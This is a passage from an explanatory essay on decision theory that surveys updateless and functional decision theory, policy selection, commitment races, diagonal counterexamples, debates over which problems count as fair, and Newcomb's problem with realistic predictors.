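The agent runs this simulation and learns the predictor's forecast. From then on it gives that forecast probability 1, whichever option it considers. With the contents of the opaque box fixed, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so the agent does that. The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything, because the agent would take both boxes whichever forecast it learned. She therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't compute the forecast might have treated it as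 depending on its own choice, taken one box and got $1,000,000.

Slepnev modeled this case, known as "agent simulates predictor", using proof searches. The predictor uses strong axioms but checks only proofs up to a certain length. The agent uses only PA but searches much longer, so it can retrace her whole search and prove whether the box is full. It then takes both boxes. If the two swap methods, the agent can no longer run her search to the end, but its strong axioms prove that PA never proves a falsehood. It can therefore prove that the box is full exactly when it takes one box, so it takes only one. In the original arrangement, PA can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that the agent is right not to trust her, even though it ends up with only $1,000.

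One reader thought that UDT should take one box even when it knows the box is empty, for the same reason that it pays Omega after losing the coin toss. That policy is desirable, but the proof-based versions can't prove that taking one box leads to a forecast of one box. "Don't simulate the predictor" would also solve this problem, but only this one, and UDT as formalised has no general notion of when to stop thinking.

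### Naming nine

Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game of Slepnev's in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human. The human knows hardly anything about UDT except that it is a powerful predictor, and reasons that it will foresee a 9 and choose the best response. So the human writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, the highest number that keeps the total from exceeding 10. The agent gets $1 and the human gets $9, even though the agent is the better predictor.

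A reader objected that the agent should refuse to be the sort of player who answers 9 with 1, because the human writes 9 only because they expect that answer. A proof-based UDT agent can't reason this way, since it has already proved that the human writes 9. Always writing 5 would deter a human who knew about the policy, but it earns nothing against one who writes 9 regardless.

Yudkowsky and Dai had argued about such cases in 2009. Yudkowsky held that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power, because it can always use less. Dai answered that if you decide to think less, opponents who reason as you do may decide the same, and others may not believe you. An agent that everyone knows is slow gets the advantage without facing either problem. The fix "decide before your opponent does" works only in some games. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the player who can predict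 the other's move wins.

### A hasty reasoner and a patient one

The same difficulty arises without an opponent to outguess. Suppose Omega runs the counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for the $100 if the digit is odd. Before you compute the digit, a disposition to pay is worth $4,950, as with the coin. Once you have computed that it is odd, paying just loses $100. If a UDT agent's mathematical intuition has already worked out the digit, ignoring its observations won't help. The agent also has to be updateless about mathematics, acting on the beliefs it had before it did the calculation.

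Demski's proposal in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* is to run a logical inductor briefly, let it choose a policy, and let the same inductor carry out that policy after much more thought. If *m* = *f*(*n*) is a day much earlier than *n*, the rule is:

Policy selection: find the policy π with the highest Eₘ(U | the agent follows π), then return π(Pₙ)

Here Pₙ stands for the prices on day *n*, and a policy is a program that turns those prices into an action. "Take the action that ranks highest under Pₙ" is one policy, and "take one box regardless of Pₙ" is another. The agent also tries policies at random now and then, which is how it learns to take $10 rather than $5.

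Suppose the weak predictor thinks for an hour and the agent for a year. If the agent chooses its policy after ten minutes, it doesn't yet know the forecast, and the predictor has time to work out which policy it chose. At that point the agent expects the box to be full if it one-boxes, so it chooses to take one box and gets the million. If it waits two hours, it may already know the forecast, in which case it will again take both boxes.

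The early reasoner can even gain by sometimes taking both boxes. If the predictor fills the box whenever she is at least 95% sure of one-boxing, the best policy is to take one box just over 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise. The box is still full, and the agent gets about $50 more on average than by always taking one box. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to her confidence, each percentage point of two-boxing gains the agent $10 and costs $10,000, so the agent always takes one box.

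An agent using policy selection also pays Omega when the digit is too hard for the early reasoner to compute, and it refuses to pay in Evidential Blackmail. Demski's example about planting flowers shows how an agent can choose its policy too late. Someone builds an agent and switches it on only if they can predict that it will plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting but would rather plant than never have existed. An early reasoner that doesn't yet know it exists will choose to plant. But if the builder includes facts about the agent in its starting axioms, it may infer that it exists before it chooses a policy, and then it sees no reason to plant.

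### How early is too early?

The rule does not specify *f*. If *f* grows too fast, the early reasoner already knows the digit or the forecast, so choosing early has no advantage. If it grows too slowly, a reasoner whose beliefs are still chaotic chooses the policy, and the agent takes longer to learn anything. To pay Omega when the bet is on easier arithmetic, the agent has to choose its policy while it still thinks some quite silly arithmetic might be true.

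A still earlier reasoner could choose *f*. Demski had considered this in *Predictable Exploration*, which calls a similar two-stage method a "hackish" form of updatelessness about mathematics. Adding stages may help in particular cases, but someone still has to decide which stage comes first, and that stage has the least information. Another reader suggested looking for Omegas and weak predictors at the start and dealing with each one immediately. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs aren't good enough for it to recognise them.

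If *f* keeps growing, no choice of *f* keeps the agent crossing Troll Bridge forever, because the early reasoner eventually finds the proof against crossing. Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" that gives little insight, although it handles more problems than any other trick he knew of.

Demski's proposal suggests a different view of logical counterfactuals. Someone designing an agent can ask what would happen if a different program stood in its place. The agent itself can't easily do this, because it is part of the situation it is reasoning about. But it can go back to an earlier state of its own knowledge and condition on each policy from there, as EDT would. On this view, "what would happen if" has a series of answers from reasoners who have thought for different lengths of time, and no single correct one. I find no argument in the proposal that any one point in the series is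 right, and Demski himself concludes that a principled choice would be surprising.

### Racing to commit

Timing is harder when the other side has to choose it too. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, with payoffs such as these:

| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 0 | −10 |
| You go straight | 10 | −100 |

If you visibly throw your steering wheel out of the window, the other driver's best reply is to swerve, and you get 10. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences will therefore want to commit as soon as possible, and that the results can be disastrous. Being first depends mainly on whether the other agent learns of your commitment before making its own, rather than on clock time, and the other agent can learn of your commitment just by thinking about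 you.

Suppose you can commit now or wait and see. Let *q* be the chance that the other driver is committing at this moment, and suppose that two drivers who both wait will both swerve. Then the two options are worth:

Commit: 10(1 − q) − 100q  
Wait: −10q

Committing is better whenever *q* is below 10%. If two drivers each put *q* at 5%, each values committing at 4.5 and waiting at −0.5, so both commit and each loses 100. Their arithmetic is correct, but both thought too little about drivers like themselves.

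Agents can end up in the same position while trying to be fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies but disagree about what bullying is. The first uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose they are dividing 100 units and the first system has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each system 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 33 and the second about 67. If each insists on its share by its own standard, they demand about 117 units in total, and each sees the other as the bully.

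*The Commitment Races problem* argues that even intelligent agents might make stupid commitments, because they are under pressure to commit before they are wise enough to see the mistake. Both agents would do better if they learned more first, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the other. People rarely ruin each other this way, perhaps because they can't bind themselves so easily. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until she got candy. She couldn't bind herself to carry out the threat, but a program that can rewrite its own code might be able to. Kokotajlo says he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

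### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updatelessness about mathematics, argued in 2024 that becoming updateless doesn't end the race, even though it is like making a great many commitments at once. An updateless agent does what looks best by its prior, so if it starts out expecting timid opponents, it will commit to going straight. Learning more would correct that expectation. But an agent that lets its action depend on what it learns about its opponent also gives the opponent a way to control that action.

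Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use, because the same problem arises in that decision. If the decision depends on all the information, others can exploit that dependence. If it doesn't, the agent has made the decision from its prior. An agent can escape this if it knows exactly what it will face, but it usually doesn't. For example, if the only use for the trillionth digit of pi were to answer a question on a quiz show, the agent could plan to compute the digit there and ignore it everywhere else.

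Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information. They respond to each new fact as their earlier selves would have wanted, so learning a fact can't hurt them unless somebody punishes them for knowing it. Soto agrees that an updateless agent can plan to use what it learns, but argues that it has to choose the plan from its prior, and agents with different priors may choose conflicting plans. Soto's position seems stronger to me, since both drivers in the example follow their priors perfectly.

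Another defence gives the agent a better policy for Chicken. It first proposes a fair coin toss to decide who swerves, which is worth 0 on average to each driver. If the other driver has already committed to going straight, it goes straight too with a probability *p* just high enough to make that commitment a bad idea:

10(1 − p) − 100p < 0

This holds when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. At 10%, the bully averages −1 and would have done better to accept the coin toss. The policy does badly against a driver who has committed anyway, averaging −19 when swerving would have given −10. Soto asks why the other side should accept this idea of fairness when it could commit to punishing any idea of fairness that differs from its own.

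According to Soto, Yudkowsky also expects very intelligent agents to find some way to coordinate. Soto compares this to expecting a better Go player to find it easier to beat a copy of itself. Greater intelligence helps agents cooperate, but it also helps them find ways to get a little more than their share.

Kosoy argues that no rule can avoid the problem entirely. In Chicken, any sensible rule swerves when it faces a rock with "straight" written on it. If an ideal rule playing against itself always leads to one definite outcome, that outcome must treat both players alike, so with these payoffs neither can average more than 0, while the rock gets 10 against the same rule. Kosoy doesn't take this as an objection to updatelessness. She has sketched agents that start by demanding the best outcome they can imagine and gradually lower their demands until they agree, but how well each one does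 still depends on its prior.

### Keeping an open mind

One compromise is for an agent to be updateless about observations but act on everything it has calculated. It then never has a reason to avoid thinking. However, it refuses to pay Omega when the bet is on a digit of pi that it has computed. One proponent was willing to accept this loss because such bets seem rare. Soto doubts that other agents would all keep to the same limit. The boundary between observation and calculation is also unclear. The user of Drescher's theorem prover, for example, learns a mathematical fact by looking at a screen.

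A different compromise lets the agent reconsider when it thinks of something new. An agent can be wrong about the chance of a possibility, but it can also fail to think of the possibility at all. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose a rule for the second case:

1. When you become aware of a new possibility, work out what prior you should have had if you had been aware of it from the start.
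2. Choose the best policy by that revised prior, and follow it even if it departs from your earlier commitment.

Suppose a driver resolved to go straight because she put the chance of meeting another committed driver at 5%. She then thinks of a kind of opponent she had never considered, and judges that the chance should have been 20%. Under the revised prior, committing is worth −12 and waiting is worth −2, so she drops her resolution if she still can. Seeing the other driver throw out a steering wheel wouldn't count as a new possibility, because she had already allowed for that.

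A critic objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up some of its value. *Open-minded updatelessness* replies that the agent loses nothing in the relevant sense, because it does what would have been best by the prior it now thinks it should have started with. That answers the charge of irrationality, but an opponent may still try to win by giving the agent new things to think about. Soto sees the proposal as a sensible way to choose among partial commitments, which leaves the trade-off in place.

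Demski defended the approach in *In defense of open-minded UDT*, where the discussion turned to imaginary lizards who reward agents for refusing to pay counterfactual muggers in other worlds. An updateless agent whose prior gives the lizards non-negligible weight can't dismiss them just because it has never seen one. Bounded utility would limit how much their rewards matter, as it does with Pascal's mugger.

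### Later proposals

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), recommends committing before you simulate the other side. An agent that has already bound itself to retaliate gives a blackmailer no reason to threaten it. Within days, its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw. The revised post claims only that if both sides race to commit and their demands overlap slightly, the method can keep the overlap from becoming a disaster. Another proposal imposes a delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each side can withdraw after seeing what the others have done, but the delay can start new races.

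Other researchers accept that agents may clash and try to make the clash less harmful. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents play a game that leaves none of them worse off than without it, however they would have played. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published an agenda on such improvements in April 2026. In Chicken, both drivers might agree to use padded cars, so that each loses 20 in a crash instead of 100. If they choose exactly as they would have in ordinary cars, they crash no more often and lose less in each crash.

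But if they respond to the padding, committing becomes worthwhile whenever the chance that the other driver is committing is below 50%, rather than below 10% as in ordinary cars. Two drivers who each put that chance at 30% would then both commit and crash, when in ordinary cars they would have waited. So both drivers have to promise, as part of the agreement and before either throws out a steering wheel, to ignore the padding when choosing.

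## Deciding whether a counterexample counts

Every rule described so far loses money or earns less than a rival in some problem. That can't be enough to refute a rule, because anyone can build such a problem for any rule.

### A losing problem for every rule

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) describes a problem intended as a counterexample to any decision rule R. You may take either a transparent box holding $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. You know that someone has worked out what R recommends in this problem, and that she left the opaque box empty if R permits taking it and put $2,000 inside if R forbids taking it.

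| R permits | Opaque box holds | A follower of R gets | The most anyone can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

Whatever R permits, following it doesn't guarantee the most that anyone could get. This problem is a *diagonal problem*, meaning one built to penalise whatever a given rule recommends. Adding an exception for it only produces a new rule, which has a diagonal problem of its own. So no rule earns the most in every problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept this for FDT.

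Two familiar complaints about Newcomb's problem don't apply here. Nobody has to predict your choice. They only have to compute what R recommends, which R's followers must be able to do themselves. R's followers also can't say that they had worse options than other people, as Joyce says of those who take both boxes, because the boxes' contents are the same for every player.

The principle behind taking both boxes has the same problem. As Schwarz states it, you should never pick an option when you can name another that you know would leave you better off. Someone who knows what R recommends also knows what is in the opaque box. If R requires her to take the transparent box, she passes up $2,000 that she knows is in the opaque one. Otherwise, R permits her to take the opaque box when she knows it is empty. So no rule that its followers can compute satisfies this principle in every case.

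One defense of R is that it is right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the other. This would make the rational choice depend on which rule you already follow, since people who follow another rule are surely right to take the $2,000. Skalse also considers the defense that the two groups face different problems, because only R's followers learn something about the box from their own choice. By that standard, followers of EDT and CDT who know their own theories don't face the same Newcomb's problem either, and comparing their winnings there would prove nothing.

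### Games against a simulated TDT agent

*Problematic Problems for TDT* applies the idea to timeless decision theory (TDT). It begins with a case that few people would count against TDT, in which Omega leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who follows TDT and puts $1 million in it for everyone else.

In the next case, Omega has already simulated a TDT agent facing this problem, and it put $1 million in the opaque box only if the simulated agent took that box alone. It doesn't examine the actual player. The transparent box holds $1,000 as usual. A TDT player can't choose differently from the simulation, so she compares $1 million with $1,000 and takes only the opaque box. Players who don't use TDT can follow her reasoning, conclude that the million is there, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. If the transparent box held $999,000, they would get almost twice as much as she does.

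In another case there are ten boxes, and you may take one. Omega has run many simulations of a TDT agent and put $1 million in the box that the agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest number if there is a tie. A TDT agent does best by choosing each box with equal probability. The boxes then tie, so the million is in box 1, and she finds it 10% of the time. Anyone else can work this out and take box 1. With a thousand boxes, her chance falls to 0.1%.

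One suggested fix is to give each TDT agent a label in its code. If Omega simulated Alice, then Bob, whose code differs only in the label, can see that he isn't the simulation and take both boxes. Bob must still recognise Alice as a copy when they play a Prisoner's Dilemma, but their positions there are symmetrical because each sees an opponent with a different label. The fix may work for Bob, but Omega can always simulate Bob instead of Alice.

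A variant discussed in the comments treats the theories more evenly. Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. The simulated CDT agent takes both and the simulated TDT agent takes one, so the box is full half the time. The average winnings are:

TDT: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000  
CDT: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

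Everyone would get $1,000 if TDT agents also took both boxes, and $1 million if CDT agents took only one. Following CDT therefore costs its agents $499,000 each, but they still finish $1,000 ahead of the TDT agents.

A commenter usefully distinguished doing as well as you can from doing better than everyone else. If Omega gave every CDT agent $1 billion for showing up, a TDT agent should still try to leave with $1 million instead of $1,000. This suggests judging a rule by whether its followers do as well as they could have done. But the rules disagree about what else would have changed if those followers had chosen differently, and therefore about how well they could have done.

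### Does "fair" have a definition?

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim for FDT to *fair* problems. Informally, these are problems in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why you take one box. A problem in which a mind reader pays people for following EDT is unfair, and so is one in which the mind reader pays them for what they would do in some other problem.

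The condition doesn't clearly exclude the game with the simulated TDT agent, because Omega never looks at the player's theory and any two players who make the same choice get the same amount. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar difficulty in a footnote. In their example, someone has a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows CDT, may win. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's result with Carl's in a game where he must avoid acting like a copy of himself.

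This matched comparison reverses the result of the two-box game. In Carl's version, Omega simulates a CDT agent, which takes both boxes, so the opaque box is empty and Carl gets $1,000. A TDT agent gets $1 million in the version where Omega simulates a TDT agent.

But to make the comparison, someone has to notice which part of the problem refers to the player's rule. In the original game, Carl just faces two full boxes. His payoffs would be the same if Omega had filled them on a whim, but then the problem would have no reference to the player's rule to swap. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know a principled way to translate problems in general.

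Defenders of CDT can also define fair problems differently. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that they will call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome depends partly on the contents of a box that the agent can't control. No rule can earn more than CDT if payoffs may depend only on what agents actually do, but other rules can earn more if payoffs may also depend on accurate forecasts of what agents will do. Schwarz concludes that there is no independent criterion by which FDT always wins. "Only count fair problems" is therefore another informal fix. It excludes the mind reader, as everyone wanted, but whoever applies it must still decide which of the disputed problems are fair.

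A narrower test is whether a rule makes its followers lose money when they could have declined at no cost. A diagonal problem can make followers of any rule miss a gain, but it can't make them lose money if they decline the offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, in which a CDT buyer pays $1 for a box and loses 25 cents on average, is therefore stronger evidence against CDT than a problem in which CDT's followers only win less than others. However, a rule of declining every offer would also pass this test.

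### "Why ain'cha rich?"

People who take one box often ask those who take both why they aren't rich if they're so smart. David Lewis, who defended CDT, answered in a 1981 paper, *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, that the riches were reserved for the irrational. The million usually isn't there when people who take both boxes choose, so they can't have thrown it away. Gibbard and Harper had already argued that we can't infer what is rational from the rewards of a predictor who richly rewards irrationality. The same objection applies to EDT when both boxes are transparent, because its followers then nearly always go home with $1,000.

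Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, agrees that being irrational can be an advantage. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay her $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. The blackmailer might not have threatened someone who was bound to refuse, he argues, but she has threatened you, and you can't change that now. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

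His stronger objection is that "FDT agents do better" is undefined until someone says how to measure success. The choice of measure matters in an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, where a blackmailer demands $1,000 to withhold information that would cost you $1 million. She threatens only people she expects to pay, but she wrongly expects this of 0.09% of those who would refuse.

| | Average loss per person | Average loss per person threatened |
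|---|---|---|
| Pays, as CDT recommends | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuses, as FDT recommends | $900 | $1,000,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares use the first column, which gives FDT credit for the threats its followers never receive. Schwarz prefers to judge a rule by its performance in each decision problem, regardless of how its followers came to face it, though he concedes he can't prove this test is better. A commenter objected that if the predictor is perfect, nobody who would refuse ever receives a threat. That is true, but Schwarz's examples involve predictors who are sometimes wrong.

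In Schwarz's Procreation case, the first kind of measure has a stranger result. Having children would make your life miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice, and he followed FDT. Let a good life be worth 100, a miserable one 10 and never existing 0, and suppose that your father did what FDT recommends with a probability of 95%. FDT then compares

Have children: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5  
Don't: 0.05 × 100 = 5

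In this case, FDT recommends having children and being miserable. CDT takes your existence for granted, compares a value of 10 for having children with 100 for not having them, and recommends against it. An engineer who could design only you would choose CDT, because your father has already made his choice. An engineer who was designing the whole family might choose FDT. Most people who ask what they should do are asking only about their own choice, so this case is a good objection to FDT.

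Schwarz adds that a designer who wants an agent to resist blackmail can give a CDT agent enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in. Likewise, an agent who cares as much about her twin's prison sentence as about her own will stay silent in a Prisoner's Dilemma. These designs are sensible, but they change what the agent wants, so they don't help someone who cares only about her own sentence.

Perhaps the two sides are answering different questions. One proposal is to rename the updateless project *commitment theory*. Decision theory would ask which act is rational now, and commitment theory would ask what you should have bound yourself to do. Lewis could then say that taking both boxes is rational, but that it would have been wise to make yourself unable to. This removes a quarrel over the word "rational" but leaves the practical question of whether to keep such a commitment when, as in Bomb,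 keeping it will kill you. Commitment theory would also still need a starting date and an account of what would have followed from each commitment.

### A few defectors among many cooperators

Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* describes a population that makes the question of earnings harder. Most members follow TDT or UDT, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell which are which. They play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs.

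With the usual payoffs, suppose that a share *f* of the population follows TDT. If TDT recommends cooperating, its followers average 2*f*. If it recommends defecting, everyone defects and gets 1. TDT agents therefore cooperate when *f* is above one half. The CDT agents defect and average

3f + (1 − f) = 2f + 1

which is always 1 more than the TDT agents get. When 99% of the population follows TDT, the averages are 1.98 for TDT and 2.98 for CDT. A CDT agent who converted would lose by it, although supporters of TDT often argue that CDT agents would want to rewrite themselves.

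The CDT agents do well because the others take them for probable copies. Like cheating in a community of honest people, this works only while few do it. If higher earners had more offspring, the share of TDT agents would fall to one half, at which point cooperation would stop and everyone would get 1. TDT does better if we compare whole populations that each follow a single rule, with 2 per member against CDT's 1, but CDT does better if we compare neighbours in the mixed population. Both comparisons are correct, so a defender of TDT has to explain why the first matters more.

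### Putting the standard into the mathematics

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, objects that philosophers often declare one theory better than another without giving a measure. Sjölander's own measure is the average utility that a population would get if someone made everybody follow a given theory, for instance by teaching it in schools:

E(U(d)), where *d* is the theory that everyone follows

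The paper also proposes a new rule, *personal decision theory*, under which each agent maximises the utility she herself would get. CDT, as Sjölander defines it, uses the average effect on the population. Suppose 60% of people would have a good life, worth 1, if they smoked and a bad one, worth 0, if they didn't, while the opposite is true for the other 40%. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes, and the average utility is 0.6. If everyone follows personal decision theory, only those who benefit smoke, and the average is 1.

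Sjölander proves that no theory scores higher than personal decision theory if the agents' models are correct and a theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. The proof relies mainly on the first condition, because an agent with a correct model of her own case knows exactly what each act will bring her. Sjölander also suspects that some authors meant CDT in this personal sense.

The second condition fails in Newcomb's problem, because the theory you follow may affect the prediction as well as your choice. Assume that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. Let Δ be the amount by which the chance of a "both boxes" prediction rises if everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. CDT's average then exceeds EDT's by

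$1,000 − Δ × $1,000,000

If the predictor looks only at age and education, Δ is zero and CDT earns $1,000 more than EDT. If she can tell perfectly which theory people follow, Δ is 1 and EDT earns $999,000 more than CDT. CDT earns more only if Δ is below 0.1%. Personal decision theory also recommends taking both boxes, so it earns the same as CDT.

This formula improves on arguing about "the" predictor because it identifies the fact about her that matters. Lewis could accept that these numbers show which theory a government should teach, but he would say that this doesn't settle which act is rational once the boxes are full. The measure also assumes everyone follows the same theory, so it can't capture the success of a few CDT agents among many TDT agents. Sjölander leaves interactions between agents to later work.

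Vanessa Kosoy has translated FDT, CDT and EDT into a single, more abstract framework. In it, a decision problem contains a set of policies, a loss to minimise, and a probability distribution over what happens under each policy. FDT treats these distributions as logical counterfactuals, and CDT treats them as causal ones. EDT obtains them from the agent's beliefs by conditioning on the policy and on having reached the point of decision.

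Kosoy calls a problem *formally causal* if any two policies give the same probability to every course of events that is consistent with both. The three rules agree on such problems if CDT's causal assumptions match FDT's distributions. In Newcomb's problem, the assumptions and distributions don't match, because CDT holds the prediction fixed.

A weaker condition, *pseudocausality*, requires that the outcome never depend on what you would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor violates this condition. The predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who would take both boxes on seeing the million, so the outcome depends on what they would do in a situation they never face. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, that situation can arise, and the problem satisfies the condition. Counterfactual mugging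 also satisfies it. Kosoy proves that in pseudocausal problems a version of the infra-Bayesian worst-case rule agrees with FDT if the problem is repeated often enough.

Pseudocausality is a mathematical property of a problem, so applying it doesn't require a judgment about what is fair. However, the theorem uses FDT as the standard of a correct choice, and Kosoy thinks FDT's counterfactuals are poorly defined. Kosoy therefore suggests judging a rule instead by whether an agent who follows it would ever gain by binding itself in advance. This standard doesn't rely on FDT, but a follower of Lewis can reject it for the old reason that you may gain by binding yourself to an irrational act.

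### Newcomb's problem with realistic predictors

Some philosophers would ignore Newcomb's problem because they think nobody will ever face it. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) cites Ahmed, who calls it science fiction, and José Luis Bermúdez, who challenged people to describe a case that could really happen. Neal takes up the challenge in order to defend CDT. EDT and CDT disagree whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so a realistic case doesn't need a very accurate predictor.

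Neal's predictor sorts people into categories, such as graduates with high blood pressure, and looks up what people in each category have usually done. Suppose there are two categories of equal size. In one, 70% of people take one box, and in the other, 30% do. The predictor forecasts the choice of each category's majority and is right 70% of the time. If you don't know what people in your category tend to do, your own choice is evidence about it. Under EDT, taking one box is therefore worth $700,000 and taking both is worth $301,000.

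Once we know how the prediction works, taking both boxes looks much better. The predictor has filled the box either for everyone in your category or for no one in it. Changing your mind won't change your blood pressure, so you get $1,000 more by taking both. Neal hopes everybody will agree.

The example counts only if nothing you know about yourself would change your estimate of the predictor's accuracy. Neal illustrates this with a story that other authors wrote to mock people who take both boxes. A predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. This makes her case the transparent version of the problem. If she didn't know how philosophy students choose, but had once been a military intelligence officer, she might doubt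 that the predictor's record with ordinary students applied to her.

Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction of a human being would require simulating that person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the participant or the simulation. Suppose you give each possibility a 50% chance. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real box, and if you are the participant, it costs you $1,000. CDT then favours one box by

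0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Neal concludes that CDT is right in both kinds of case. The calculation assumes that a simulated person wants the real person to be rich, but a purely selfish simulation would not care about that.

These examples are a serious problem for EDT but a smaller one for FDT. A functional decision theorist can also take both boxes when the predictor uses blood pressure, which doesn't depend on the output of anyone's reasoning, and take one box when the predictor runs a simulation. CDT and FDT would still disagree about a predictor who foresees a choice accurately by some shortcut, without creating anyone who might be you. Neal doubts that human choices can be predicted this way. It is easier to imagine predicting a short computer program this way, since someone can often prove what it will output without running it.

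### Leaving some cases to judgement

Given these disputes, an author might stop looking for a rule that covers every problem. EDT and CDT agree about bets on coins and most everyday choices, so the author could restrict a rule to problems in which nobody predicts the agent, and leave cases with blackmailers and predictors to judgement. Briggs's comparison with voting suggests that any rule will have to give up some attractive principle anyway.

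There may also be no single right answer. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* points out that a physical agent will do whatever its software and the laws of physics determine. Asking which decision theory is better therefore means asking what would happen if something were different, and one could imagine changing several things. The question "which rule does better?" has two answers in the blackmail table and two more in the mixed population. *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer, we should not give it any credence* quotes Caspar Oesterheld, who suspects that agreeing on a measure would be about as hard as agreeing on a theory.

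Soares and Fallenstein reject the restriction. They want a procedure that reliably identifies the best available action in every setting, and they care little whether it is called decision theory. Their difficult cases need only another party who knows something about how you decide and acts on what they expect you to do, not a fantastical predictor. In Parfit's case, keeping promises is the better disposition even if the driver judges hitchhikers correctly only a little over 53% of the time. A rule that applied only when nobody could predict you at all would exclude most dealings between people who know each other.

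The restriction also has to become part of the rule, because CDT's formula still gives an answer outside its proper domain. For example, it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem even if the restriction is meant to exclude that problem. An agent with a restricted rule therefore needs a way to tell whether the rule covers its current problem, and something to do if it doesn't. It's reasonable to tell a person to use their judgement, but a programmer would have to specify that judgement in the program.
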